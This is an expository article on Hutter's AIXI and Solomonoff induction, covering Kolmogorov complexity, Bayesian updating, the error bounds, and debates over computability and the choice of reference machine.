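# Universal artificial intelligence and superintelligence: the AIXI theory, its assumptions, and whether it is a step or an endpoint

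## What universal artificial intelligence is, and the ideas it rests on

Universal artificial intelligence is the mathematical theory of agents that should do well in every computable environment, meaning any whose behaviour a computer program could reproduce. Its central object is AIXI, an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter first described in 2000. AIXI starts with no knowledge of its surroundings, only a preference for simple explanations. It learns from whatever happens and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is an equation, and no computer can run it. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes it as "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm".

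Most of the ideas in the theory are older than the theory itself. Its model of an agent comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Its definition of simplicity comes from the theory of computation, and its rule for learning comes from eighteenth-century probability theory.

### The agent and its environment

An agent takes an action, and the environment, which is everything outside the agent, returns an observation and a numerical reward. This cycle repeats, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible.

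In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) illustrates the loop with a guessing game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether none, one or two will land heads. The player wins both coins for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one, and then the game repeats. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the winnings, a dollar or nothing, are the reward.

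After two rounds, the record might read: guessed one, saw two, won nothing; guessed one, saw one, won a dollar. The full record of actions, observations and rewards so far is the *history*. A *policy* is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history. "Always guess one" is a policy, and with fair coins it is the best one, because one head comes up half the time, while no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time.

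But the player may not know that the coins are fair. If each coin lands heads with probability $p$, two heads come up with probability $p^2$ and exactly one head with probability $2p(1-p)$, so two heads are more likely than one when $p$ is above two thirds. A better policy would therefore count the heads and switch its guess to two if the count suggests that $p$ is that high. This policy needs the whole history as its input, since the last round alone gives very little evidence about the bias.

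The environment is also a rule. It gives the probability of each observation and reward, given the history and the latest action. Write $\pi$ for the policy, $\mu$ for the environment, and $x_t$ for the observation and reward in round $t$. The probability of any particular two-round history is then

$$\pi(a_1)\;\mu(x_1 \mid a_1)\;\pi(a_2 \mid a_1x_1)\;\mu(x_2 \mid a_1x_1a_2),$$

with policy and environment taking turns. Textbook reinforcement learning usually adds a restriction, the Markov assumption, under which the current state alone fixes the odds of what comes next. Universal AI drops it. The environment's response may depend on anything that has happened since the first round, which is why Legg can put a game of chess, the landing of an aeroplane and the writing of a prize-winning novel into the same form.

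The coin game is unusually forgiving because the guesses have no effect on the coins. In chess, each move changes the positions that can come up later, and a bad one may lose the game. A chess-playing agent has to predict its opponent and also choose a move based on that prediction. Choosing a move can be hard even for an agent that knows the opponent's full strategy.

### What a program can and cannot compute

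The word "computable" has an exact meaning, which goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 paper. A Turing machine is an imaginary device with a finite number of internal states and an endless tape of squares, each of which holds one symbol. At every step the machine reads a symbol, and a fixed table determines, from that symbol and the current state, which symbol it writes, which way it moves, and which state it enters next. For example, a machine that starts in state 1 will print 010101 forever if in state 1 it writes 0, moves right and enters state 2, and in state 2 it writes 1, moves right and returns to state 1.

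Turing saw that such a table is a string of symbols, so one machine's table can be written on another machine's tape. He used this to construct a *universal* Turing machine, which reads the description of any other machine and carries out that machine's steps. Programmers now call this description a program. An ordinary computer would be a universal machine if it had infinite memory and never broke down.

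Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that Turing machines can compute everything that any mechanical procedure can. Nobody can prove it, because "mechanical procedure" is an informal idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Turing Machines* cites as evidence that nobody has found a counterexample and that the rival definitions of computability from the 1930s, which looked quite different, all cover the same functions.

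This is a broad notion of computability. It sets no limit on the length of the tape or the number of steps, so a function counts as computable even if computing it would take more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. If the thesis is right, no future hardware, however powerful, could compute an uncomputable function.

The halting problem is the standard example of something uncomputable. Suppose a program H could take any program and any input, and correctly report whether that program would ever stop when run on that input. We could then write a second program, D, that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when run on its own text, and then does the opposite. If H reports that the program stops, D loops for ever, and if H reports that it never stops, D stops. When D is run on its own text, it stops only if H reported that it never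 would, and loops for ever only if H reported that it would stop. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

If a program eventually stops, anyone can confirm this by running it and waiting. But if it is still running after a thousand years, no general method can tell whether it will ever stop.

### Simplicity as program length

Universal AI needs a way to rank explanations by simplicity that does not depend on personal taste. It uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, named after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal Turing machine, called the *reference machine*, print $x$ and stop.

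A million 1s in a row have very low complexity, since one line of code prints them. The digits of π look patternless, but Legg estimates that a program for them is perhaps ten times as long, which is still tiny next to a million digits. A record of a million coin tosses, however, will almost certainly have no description much shorter than itself, because short programs are far scarcer than strings. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n-10$ bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits.

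The definition doesn't depend on running time, so a three-line program that would take a billion years to run counts as simpler than a ten-line program that finishes at once.

A string's complexity depends on the reference machine, much as the length of a program depends on the programming language, but the effect is bounded. Any universal machine can simulate any other if it is first given a translator program of fixed length. Changing the reference machine therefore shifts every string's complexity by at most a constant number of bits. This constant hardly matters for long strings, but it can exceed the complexity of short ones, so the choice of machine matters most when there is little data.

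The bigger problem is that $K$ is uncomputable, because of the halting problem. Proving that a program is the shortest one for a string requires ruling out every shorter program, and some of those will still be running, with no way to tell whether they will ever print the string and stop. A search can still approximate $K$ from above by keeping the shortest program found so far and replacing it whenever a shorter one turns up. The estimate can only fall, and it reaches the true value in the limit, but the searcher can never be certain that it has. Ordinary file compression also gives a rough upper bound on $K$.

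### Learning by Bayes' rule

An agent that does not know its environment has to weigh hypotheses about it and adjust the weights as evidence comes in. Bayes' rule gives the adjustment. Each hypothesis $h$ starts with a *prior* probability $P(h)$. After some data $D$, its new weight is the old weight times the probability that $h$ gave to the data, rescaled so that all the weights again add up to one:

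$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(D \mid h')\,P(h')}.$$

Legg gives the example of a coin that is either fair, two-headed or two-tailed, with each possibility starting at probability one third. Four tosses give four heads. This is impossible if the coin is two-tailed, so that hypothesis drops to zero. The result has probability 1/16 if the coin is fair and 1 if it is two-headed, and after rescaling these become weights of 1/17 and 16/17. A Bayesian predicts the fifth toss by taking a weighted average over the hypotheses, rather than using only the most probable one. The probability of another head is therefore $\tfrac{16}{17}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{17}\times\tfrac12 = \tfrac{33}{34}$.

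The result in that example depended heavily on the equal starting weights. Suppose instead that one coin in a thousand is two-headed and the rest are fair, which probably still overstates how common two-headed coins are. Then the same four heads raise the probability that the coin is two-headed from 0.1% to only about 1.6%, and it takes ten heads in a row to make that more likely than not. Statisticians have long argued about where priors should come from. The Bayesian reply is that with enough data the choice hardly matters. This is true except when a hypothesis starts with a probability of exactly zero, because no data can then raise it.

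So an agent for every computable environment must give each of those environments some weight at the outset. The weights cannot be equal, because there are infinitely many environments and the total has to stay finite, so the agent needs a rule for which environments get more. Take the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7. Nearly everyone expects 9 next, although the formula $2n-1+(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)$ fits the four numbers just as well and gives 33. The preference for the odd numbers is an example of Occam's razor, the advice to favour the simplest explanation that fits. The *universal prior* measures simplicity by program length, giving each hypothesis a starting weight that halves with every extra bit in its program.

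### The founding works

The American researcher Ray Solomonoff developed the universal prior. He first described his results at a conference at Caltech in 1960 and published them in two parts in March and June 1964, according to History of Information's *Solomonoff Begins Algorithmic Information Theory*. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) bases prior probabilities on the length of the inputs that a universal Turing machine needs to produce a sequence. Solomonoff offered few rigorous results at that stage. Kolmogorov proposed program length as a measure of information in 1965, and Gregory Chaitin's papers of 1966 and 1975 are also among the early works of the field now called algorithmic information theory.

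Solomonoff's method only predicts, as when someone forecasts the paths of planets without being able to change them. Hutter extended it to agents that act. In April 2000, his *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* combined decision theory, which explains how to choose well when the probabilities are known, with Solomonoff's method for predicting when they are not. It used a version of the universal prior in place of the true probabilities. Hutter called the agent AIξ, after the Greek letter xi that stood for the prior. By January 2003, when he restated the theory in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the name had become AIXI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement *The AIXI Architecture* compares the agent to an ideal scientist who starts by considering every possible environment and rules some out as data arrive. It also cautions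 that AIXI is a formal model and "far from being a blueprint for a solution".

Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* followed in 2005 with the full technical treatment. Legg, who was Hutter's doctoral student and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, wrote his 2008 thesis partly because few people other than mathematicians could follow the existing accounts. He also used the theory to build a formal measure of machine intelligence. Legg acknowledged that attempts to scale the ideas down had yet to produce an algorithm that the mainstream of the field had taken up. The current textbook is *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* by Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024). They call it both a prequel and a sequel to the earlier book because it teaches the background mathematics from the start, then covers twenty years of later work, including approximations that readers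 can program themselves.

### AGI, ASI and two uses of AIXI

Discussions of universal AI often use two other terms, AGI and ASI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system about as capable as a median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an artificial system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Both definitions follow *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and Legg. To count as ASI, a system must outperform tens of thousands of experts who cooperate well and have ten years to work on a single problem with 2010 technology. A program like AlphaGo, which is superhuman at only one board game, falls far short of this definition.

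Universal AI, by contrast, is a theory, and researchers use its central agent, AIXI, in two ways. Most authors, including Genewein and colleagues, call AIXI the theoretical limit of superintelligence, which real systems could approach but never reach. Others study it as a first model on the way to superintelligence, precise enough to prove theorems about before any superintelligence exists. The essay series *AIXI Agent foundations* takes the second approach. AIXI Labs, a safety research organisation that announced its founding in 2026, combines the two. It describes AIXI as the limit of AI capabilities, while its researcher Cole Wyeth takes, for now, what he calls a "modest stance", that no model simpler than AIXI is rich enough to show what makes ASI hard to align. The two uses are worth separating because the first is a claim about an exact agent that nobody can build, while the second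 is a bet on a research programme. The programme could succeed even if the claim were wrong, or fail even if it were right.

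## Solomonoff induction: predicting any computable sequence

An agent has to predict before it can choose well. Solomonoff's method handles the simplest version of prediction: given the beginning of a sequence of 0s and 1s, it assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. Two symbols are enough because any data a computer can store is already in 0s and 1s. The method takes every program that could have produced the sequence so far, weights each one by the universal prior, and adds up the weights of the programs that output each possible next symbol.

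### The universal distribution

The programs run on a slightly different machine from the one in the definition of Kolmogorov complexity. A *monotone machine* reads its program one bit at a time and prints its output one symbol at a time. It can't erase anything it has printed, and it may run for ever. Suppose that a fair coin decides every bit of the program. The *universal distribution* $M(x)$ is the probability that the output then begins with the string $x$:

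$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

Here $U$ is the reference machine and $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. The condition $U(p)=x*$ means that $p$ makes $U$ print $x$, perhaps followed by more symbols, and that no shorter beginning of $p$ does so. The second requirement prevents double counting, because a ten-bit program that prints $x$ still does so whatever bits follow it, and its contribution of $2^{-10}$ already covers all its longer versions.

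Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, reaches the same formula by counting. Take all programs of some great length, treat them as equally likely, and find the fraction whose output begins with $x$. A particular ten-bit program forms the beginning of one in every 1,024 of them, and a particular twenty-bit program the beginning of about one in a million. Short programs therefore carry more weight even though every full-length program started out equal. (Whether this justifies a preference for simple explanations is a separate and disputed question.)

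To predict, divide. The probability that the next symbol is $b$, after the string $x$, is

$$M(b\mid x)=\frac{M(xb)}{M(x)}.$$

### A prediction on a short sequence

Nobody can write out $M$ for a real universal machine, so this example uses a toy machine on which only three kinds of program print anything beginning with 01. An 8-bit program prints 01 over and over, and a 10-bit program prints 0110 over and over. The third kind starts with a 4-bit instruction that copies the input bits that follow, so it needs $4+n$ bits to print a string of $n$ symbols.

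The data turn out to be 010101… The table gives the weight of each kind of program, in units of 1/1024, and the probability that the next symbol continues the alternating pattern.

| Seen so far | Repeat 01 | Repeat 0110 | Copy | Next symbol fits the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 4 | 1 | 16 | 57% |
| 010 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 67% |
| 0101 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 75% |
| 010101 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 90% |
| 0101010101 | 4 | 0 | 1/16 | 99% |

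In the first row, the 8-bit program predicts 0 and has a weight of 4. The 10-bit program predicts 1 and has a weight of 1. The copying programs have a combined weight of 16, which is split evenly between 0 and 1 because the next input bit is equally likely to be either. The totals are 12 for 0 and 9 for 1, so the predicted probability of 0 is 12/21, or 57%. The next symbol is 0, which eliminates the 10-bit program.

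The 8-bit program eventually outweighs the copying programs because its weight stays constant, while they need another bit for every symbol and so lose half their weight each time. After two symbols, noise is still the better explanation, but after ten it is hardly worth considering.

### Dominance and the error bound

The main theorem about $M$ rests on one inequality. Let $\mu$ be any computable probability distribution over sequences, and let $K(\mu)$ be the length of the shortest program for it. Then for every string $x$,

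$$M(x)\;\ge\;2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x).$$

This property is called *dominance*, and the coin-tossing picture shows why it holds. With probability $2^{-K(\mu)}$, the first tosses spell out the program for $\mu$. The machine can then use the later tosses as random bits to print a sequence drawn from $\mu$, which begins with $x$ with probability $\mu(x)$. Multiplying these probabilities gives the right-hand side. The machine can also print $x$ in many other ways, so $M(x)$ is at least this large. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, state the result in this form, with the length of the machine's code in the exponent.

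If the program for $\mu$ takes 20 bits, $M$ gives every string at least $2^{-20}$, or about a millionth, of the probability that $\mu$ gives it. This factor doesn't grow with the length of the string, so over a million symbols the penalty comes to almost nothing per symbol.

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) expresses this in terms of log loss, a standard score that gives a predictor a loss of $-\log_2 p$ bits when it assigned probability $p$ to the symbol that occurred. Taking logarithms of the dominance inequality shows that $M$'s total log loss exceeds that of $\mu$ by at most $K(\mu)$ bits. A specialised predictor can still have a lower total loss than $M$ on sequences that suit it, but the difference in bits can never exceed the length of its own program. For example, a predictor that always predicts 0 with certainty has no loss on an endless string of 0s, while $M$ has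 a small loss at the start.

For a deterministic sequence $\alpha$, such as the digits of π in binary, the error bound takes four steps.

1. The true distribution gives probability 1 to every beginning of $\alpha$, so dominance reduces to $M(\alpha_1\ldots\alpha_n)\ge 2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $\alpha$. However long the sequence gets, its probability under $M$ never falls below this floor.

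2. The probability of the whole string is the product of the predictions along the way: the probability of the first symbol, times that of the second given the first, and so on. (This uses $M=1$ for the empty string.)

3. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum and the floor into a ceiling:
$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}-\ln M(\alpha_t\mid\alpha_{<t})\;\le\;K\ln 2,$$
where $\alpha_{<t}$ stands for all the symbols before the $t$-th.

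4. For any probability $p$, the shortfall $1-p$ is at most $-\ln p$. Therefore
$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(1-M(\alpha_t\mid\alpha_{<t})\bigr)\;\le\;K\ln 2.$$

The right-hand side does not contain $n$, so the inequality also holds for the infinite sequence.

If a 100-bit program generates the sequence, the probabilities that $M$ assigns to wrong symbols add up to at most $100\ln 2$, or about 69, over an infinite future. Guessing by coin toss assigns probability one half to the wrong symbol every time, so its total passes that bound after 139 symbols. In the toy example, the program has 8 bits, so the bound is 5.5, and the actual total from the second symbol onwards is about 1.8.

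The figure of 69 is exact if the 100 bits are a program for the monotone machine itself. Other ways of measuring description length require small corrections. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives the bound for a sequence with a $k$-bit description as $k\ln 2$ plus a term that grows logarithmically in $k$.

Step 3 also limits the number of mistakes. If the predictor always names the more probable symbol, it is wrong only when the right symbol had probability one half or less, and each such case uses up at least $\ln 2$ of the total. So a sequence generated by a 100-bit program can cause at most 100 mistakes. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, explain that no predictor could be expected to do much better in general, because each binary symbol can reveal at most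 one bit about its source and there are $K$ bits to learn.

Because the sum is finite, the errors shrink towards zero. The average error over the first $n$ symbols is at most $K\ln 2/n$, so it becomes small once the sequence is much longer than the program that generates it.

### Sequences with randomness in them

If the source is a biased coin, no predictor can know the next toss. The best it can do is give each outcome its true probability. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that $M$ approaches those true probabilities, and Chernov and colleagues state the bound as

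$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}\sum_{a}\bigl(M(a\mid x_{<t})-\mu(a\mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2\;\le\;K(\mu)\ln 2,$$

where $\mathbf{E}$ is the average over sequences drawn from $\mu$ and $a$ runs over the possible next symbols. The proof again starts from dominance.

The bound also limits how often $M$ can be badly wrong. With a 100-bit source, the predicted probability misses the true one by ten percentage points or more at most about 3,500 times on average over the whole infinite sequence. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, cite a related comparison with a predictor that knows $\mu$ from the start. If the informed predictor makes $E$ errors, Solomonoff's makes $E$ plus an excess that grows only like $\sqrt{E}$.

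The convergence holds with probability 1, which is slightly weaker than holding for every sequence. Chernov and colleagues point out that some sequences pass every computable test of randomness for $\mu$ but still make $M$'s predictions keep oscillating around the true values, though the chance of drawing one of these is zero.

### Why the probabilities do not add up to one

Under $M$, the probabilities of the two possible next symbols sum to less than one, because some programs print $x$ and then loop forever without printing anything more. These programs contribute to $M(x)$ but to neither $M(x0)$ nor $M(x1)$. A function that can lose probability in this way is called a *semimeasure*.

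In an example from Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), there is a probability of one half that no symbol ever appears, and otherwise the symbols are fair coin tosses. The first symbol is then 0 with probability one quarter and 1 with probability one quarter, so the two probabilities sum to one half instead of one.

Excluding the programs that stop producing output would solve the problem, but no algorithm can identify them all, because of the halting problem. According to Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), Solomonoff's 1964 paper was not fully rigorous on this point. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, made the framework precise around 1970 by admitting semimeasures. A computer can list all the semimeasures that such programs define, but it cannot list only the proper distributions.

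*Normalization* rescales the predictions to sum to one while keeping the ratio between them the same. If $M$ gives 0.6 to the symbol 0 and 0.2 to the symbol 1, the normalized predictions are 0.75 and 0.25. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the normalized predictions are those of a fair coin. Rescaling never lowers the probability of a string, so dominance still holds, and therefore so does the error bound.

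Rescaling the probabilities is convenient, but it is not obviously the right repair. Wyeth and Hutter see no canonical way to redistribute the missing probability. When the predictor is part of an agent, some authors interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of death, which makes rescaling a substantive choice.

### Approximating M from below

A computer can approximate $M(x)$ by running all programs in parallel. It runs one step of the first program, then another step of the first and one of the second, and so on. Whenever a program $p$ finishes printing $x$, the computer adds $2^{-\ell(p)}$ to a running total. The total converges to $M(x)$ from below. But, as with estimates of Kolmogorov complexity, there is no general way to tell how close the total is, because a short program that is still running could later add a large amount.

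No program can compute $M$ outright, and the proof resembles the one for the halting problem. If a program could, another program could use it to generate a sequence by always printing a symbol to which $M$ gives probability one half or less. After $t$ symbols, the probability of this sequence under $M$ would be at most $2^{-t}$, which tends to zero. This contradicts dominance, which implies that its probability can never fall below a fixed positive number, because a program generates the sequence.

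The trick works against any computable predictor, so no computable predictor can converge on every computable sequence. Sterkenburg traces the trick to Hilary Putnam, who in 1963 used an argument of this kind against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction.

Predictions are harder to approximate than $M$ itself. A prediction is the ratio $M(xb)/M(x)$, and the estimates of both the numerator and the denominator rise as the computation runs, so the estimated ratio can rise and fall repeatedly. It converges to the right value, but more computing time need not make it more accurate. The same is true of normalized predictions.

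Sterkenburg thinks this undermines the usual reassurance that Solomonoff induction can at least be approximated. Getting an actual prediction requires stopping the computation at some point. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, so it fails on some computable sequence. This argument seems right about universality, but it leaves open how much a good approximation loses on the sequences people care about.

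Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, show that the loss from approximation depends on whether it is averaged over sources or measured for a single one. If a predictor's expected log loss is at most $\eta$ bits above the ideal on sequences drawn from the universal mixture, then its extra squared error, averaged over sources according to their prior weights, is at most a constant times $\eta$. For a single source $\mu$, however, the extra squared error can reach the order of $\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$, which is very large when $\mu$ is complex.

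Their construction takes an opening that has one chance in a million under the mixture and replaces the next thousand predictions with coin tosses. The average loss is at most a thousandth of a bit, because the opening rarely occurs. But for a source that always begins that way, all thousand predictions are worthless. So an approximation can look nearly perfect on average and still fail badly on a rare source.

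### What the bound leaves open

Even for exact $M$, the bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. A short program can print a trillion 1s and then switch to something more complicated, so that many of the errors come after the trillionth symbol. As Hutter says, the total bounds give "no guarantee on the next instance", however many observations have come before.

Hutter gives the example of a sequence that has consisted entirely of 1s so far. $M$ assigns a 0 at position $n$ a probability of roughly $2^{-K(n)}$, which falls as $n$ grows but jumps whenever $n$ has a short description. If each 1 stands for a sunrise, $M$ assigns a higher probability to a failure on day $2^{20}$ than on an ordinary day nearby, because "switch after $2^{20}$ steps" takes fewer bits to describe than a switch at a number with no pattern. Hutter admits that this looks odd, but notes that people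 did expect software to fail on 1 January 2000. The total bound limits how often these spikes can be large.

The bound on total error can also greatly overestimate the errors still to come. Chernov and colleagues imagine a sequence that repeats one random-looking colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels. Describing the picture takes about six million bits, so the bound allows millions of errors, even though any sensible predictor would expect the same picture again after seeing it a few times. They prove a sharper bound for this situation, which replaces the full complexity of the source with its complexity *given the data so far* and adds a small term for the length of the data. After one picture, the remaining error is at most a modest constant.

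A more recent result concerns sequences that follow a rule only in part. Suppose every symbol appears twice in a row, as in 00110000, but no program generates the pairs. The second symbol of each pair is perfectly predictable, and the normalized probability of an error there goes to zero. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that the total error on those symbols can still be infinite, although it grows very slowly. The original bound doesn't apply because it requires the entire sequence to have a computable source.

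The same problem arises when a predictor has to label inputs that someone else supplies, such as films to sort into colour and black-and-white. The labelling rule may be simple even if the films are not. Bauwens and Kuznetsov note that a different form of $M$ avoids the infinite total by taking the inputs as given and assigning probabilities only to the labels. Work on universal agents also uses this form, with the agent's actions as the inputs.

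No bound on prediction is enough for an agent, because the bound covers only the data that arrive, and the agent's actions help determine which data those are. An agent that always opens the left-hand door will come to predict what lies behind it almost perfectly, as the theorem requires, but it can remain completely wrong about the right-hand door because it never sees the evidence that would correct it. According to Leike and Hutter, Solomonoff's guarantee doesn't carry over to AIXI because the agent may explore too little to overcome the bias in its prior.

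## Two assumptions: a computable world and a preference for simplicity

The error bounds for Solomonoff induction hold only if some program generates the data, or at least computes their probabilities. The bounds are useful only if that program is fairly short. Universal AI therefore assumes that a computer could simulate the world and that simple worlds are more likely than complicated ones.

### Could a computer simulate the world?

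The Church–Turing thesis covers what someone can work out by following a fixed procedure, so it doesn't settle whether the world is computable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) treats its extension to physics as a modern reworking. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) gives the physicist David Deutsch's 1985 version, which says that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any physical system that finite means could realise. *The Computational Status of Physics* (2008) points out that this *physical Church–Turing thesis* doesn't follow from the original, because it isn't clear that every physical machine computes something in Turing's sense.

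In *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, Piccinini (2011) distinguishes a bold form of the thesis, which holds that every physical process is computable, from a modest form about what physical systems can be used to compute. He defends only the modest form. *Hypercomputation* gives the example of a rod whose length is an uncomputable number. Such a rod would refute the bold form even if nobody could use it to compute anything. Universal AI needs something close to the bold form, because its environments include everything that affects the agent. But only the data that reach the agent need to be computable. A rod that the agent could measure to only ten digits would not be a problem, since any program can store ten digits.

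The evidence for the thesis is that physicists have simulated many systems on ordinary computers. *Physically-Relativized Church-Turing Hypotheses* (2008) mentions a proposal to adopt the thesis as an axiom, much as physicists turned their repeated failure to build perpetual motion machines into the second law of thermodynamics. The simulations are decent evidence, but they support the thesis only by induction, so a theory meant to justify induction can't rely on them much.

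The best-known dissenter is the physicist Roger Penrose. Genewein and colleagues call the thesis widely accepted but cite his proposal that explaining consciousness may require new and possibly uncomputable physics. A reader commenting on *The Unexplained Intellect* recalls Penrose's sketch of a possible uncomputable universe, in which a particle passing between two magnets swerves left or right depending on whether some Turing machine ever halts.

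Suppose the machines in this universe come up in a fixed order. No program can generate the swerves, so the error bound doesn't apply, but Solomonoff's $M$ would still predict them very well. The number of halting machines among the first million takes only 20 bits to write down. A program that contains this number can run all million machines in parallel until that many have halted, and the rest never will. So $M$'s total log loss over a million swerves is a few dozen bits plus a constant, compared with a million bits for coin-tossing. A universe in which particles always did whatever $M$ gave the lower probability would be much worse, because $M$ could do no better than coin-tossing. How much uncomputable physics would hurt the theory therefore depends on the form it took.

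A defender can also drop the claim that nature is computable. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature isn't hampered by "the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". The log-loss bound against computable predictors holds no matter what produces the data, so $M$ does well whenever some method that people could run does well. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach similarly defended induction by arguing that it succeeds wherever success is possible.

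### What a quantum AIXI changes

Quantum mechanics does not by itself contradict the assumption that the world is computable. Its randomness is consistent with the assumption as long as the probabilities are computable, and Deutsch's quantum computer computes the same functions as a Turing machine. It may be faster, but AIXI ignores running time.

Perrier (2025), in *Quantum AIXI*, redefines AIXI so that the agent and its environment are both quantum systems. An action either measures the environment, in which case the agent observes the outcome, or transforms it without measuring it. The hypotheses are the environments that a quantum Turing machine can generate, and each one's weight halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that approximates it to within a fixed error. If all the measurements are compatible, so that their order makes no difference, the agent reduces to ordinary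 AIXI.

Learning is harder for this agent. Measuring a system disturbs it, and an unknown quantum state can't be copied (the no-cloning theorem), so the agent can't re-examine the same evidence repeatedly. Descriptions can also be much longer. A string of $n$ bits never needs a program much longer than $n$ bits, but a state of $n$ quantum bits may need one whose length grows exponentially in $n$. The agent is still uncomputable. Perrier sketches a convergence theorem but leaves its proof open.

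Perrier also argues that only the quantum prior gives weight to certain quantum worlds. In these worlds, measurements on separated particles agree more often than they could if each particle carried its own predetermined results, or no consistent set of results could exist before the agent chooses what to measure. This claim seems too strong, because an environment in Hutter's theory only has to give the probability of each observation after the agent's actions, which include its choice of measurement. It need not fix any results in advance. A classical program can calculate these probabilities from the quantum equations, though very slowly, and the universal prior doesn't give slow programs less weight. The quantum version mainly changes how much computation is needed and how long the descriptions are, not which worlds the agent can learn about.

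### The argument from Occam and Epicurus

The case for the universal prior has four premises, and they are not equally secure.

*Beliefs should be probabilities, updated by Bayes' rule.* *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), by Rathmanner and Hutter, gives two defences of this. One is that anyone with inconsistent beliefs would accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Rathmanner and Hutter admit that this argument isn't rigorous, because bets don't always reveal beliefs, as when a poker player bluffs. The other is Richard Cox's 1946 theorem that degrees of belief must obey the ordinary rules of probability if they are real numbers and meet a few conditions.

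The principle of Epicurus is to keep every explanation that fits the data. For a Bayesian, this means that no hypothesis should have a prior probability of zero. Universal AI applies the principle to all computable hypotheses, so this premise relies on the world being computable.

Occam's razor gives simpler explanations more weight. Part of this preference follows from arithmetic. At most 100 hypotheses can each have a probability of 1% or more, and only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, so under any prior the weights must shrink towards zero as programs get longer. But a prior could still give one particular 500-bit program more weight than any 5-bit program. Occam's razor also doesn't determine how fast the weights should fall. Hutter's short guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* notes that any decreasing function of complexity would do, and gives $2^{-K}$ as an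 example.

AIXI measures simplicity by program length and halves a program's weight with each added bit. The usual justification is that a fair coin produces short programs more often than long ones. Sterkenburg objects that the coin need not be fair. Almost any computable source of random bits, paired with suitable machines, yields exactly the same family of universal predictors. With a coin that lands 1 nine times out of ten, a program of ten 1s has probability 35%, while a program of a single 0 has only 10%. So the link between length and probability depends on how one chooses to write the formula. Dominance guarantees that $M$ converges, and it requires only that every hypothesis has some weight. Sterkenburg doubts that Occam's razor adds anything to this guarantee.

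Defending a preference for simplicity by pointing to the past success of simple theories is circular, as Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Suppose an unknown rule turns each number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range, and we know that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. The rule "leave every number unchanged" turns 0 into 0, but a cubic formula that fits the examples equally well turns 0 into 9. There are $19^{16}$ rules that fit the examples, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible value for 0, so the examples don't favor any value without a prior preference among rules.

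The same counting argument applies when each "example" is a whole learning problem that someone has already solved, so past success can't show which preference to use on the next problem. Evolution doesn't remove the need for a preference that comes before all the data either. If creatures with every possible rule existed in equal numbers, and only those that answered correctly survived each day, the survivors of the first three days would do no better than chance on the fourth.

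### Which reference machine?

The universal prior supplies such a preference, but only relative to a reference machine. The *invariance theorem* limits how much the choice matters. If a translator of $c$ bits lets machine $U$ run the programs of machine $V$, then for every string $x$

$$M_U(x)\;\ge\;2^{-c}\,M_V(x).$$

So $U$'s total log loss is at most $c$ bits more than $V$'s on any data, and a translator in the other direction gives the reverse bound. As the data grow, the difference per symbol approaches zero.

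On finite data, however, $c$ can determine what the predictor expects. In the earlier toy example, the program that repeats 01 had 8 bits, and after ten symbols of 010101… the predictor was 99% sure that the pattern would continue. If we change the machine so that this program needs 28 bits but leave the copying instruction unchanged, the predictor is barely above 50% after ten symbols and needs thirty to reach 99%. That change adds only 20 bits. If the translator has 100,000 bits, as an interpreter for a real programming language easily might, two predictors could disagree completely for tens of thousands of symbols without violating the theorem.

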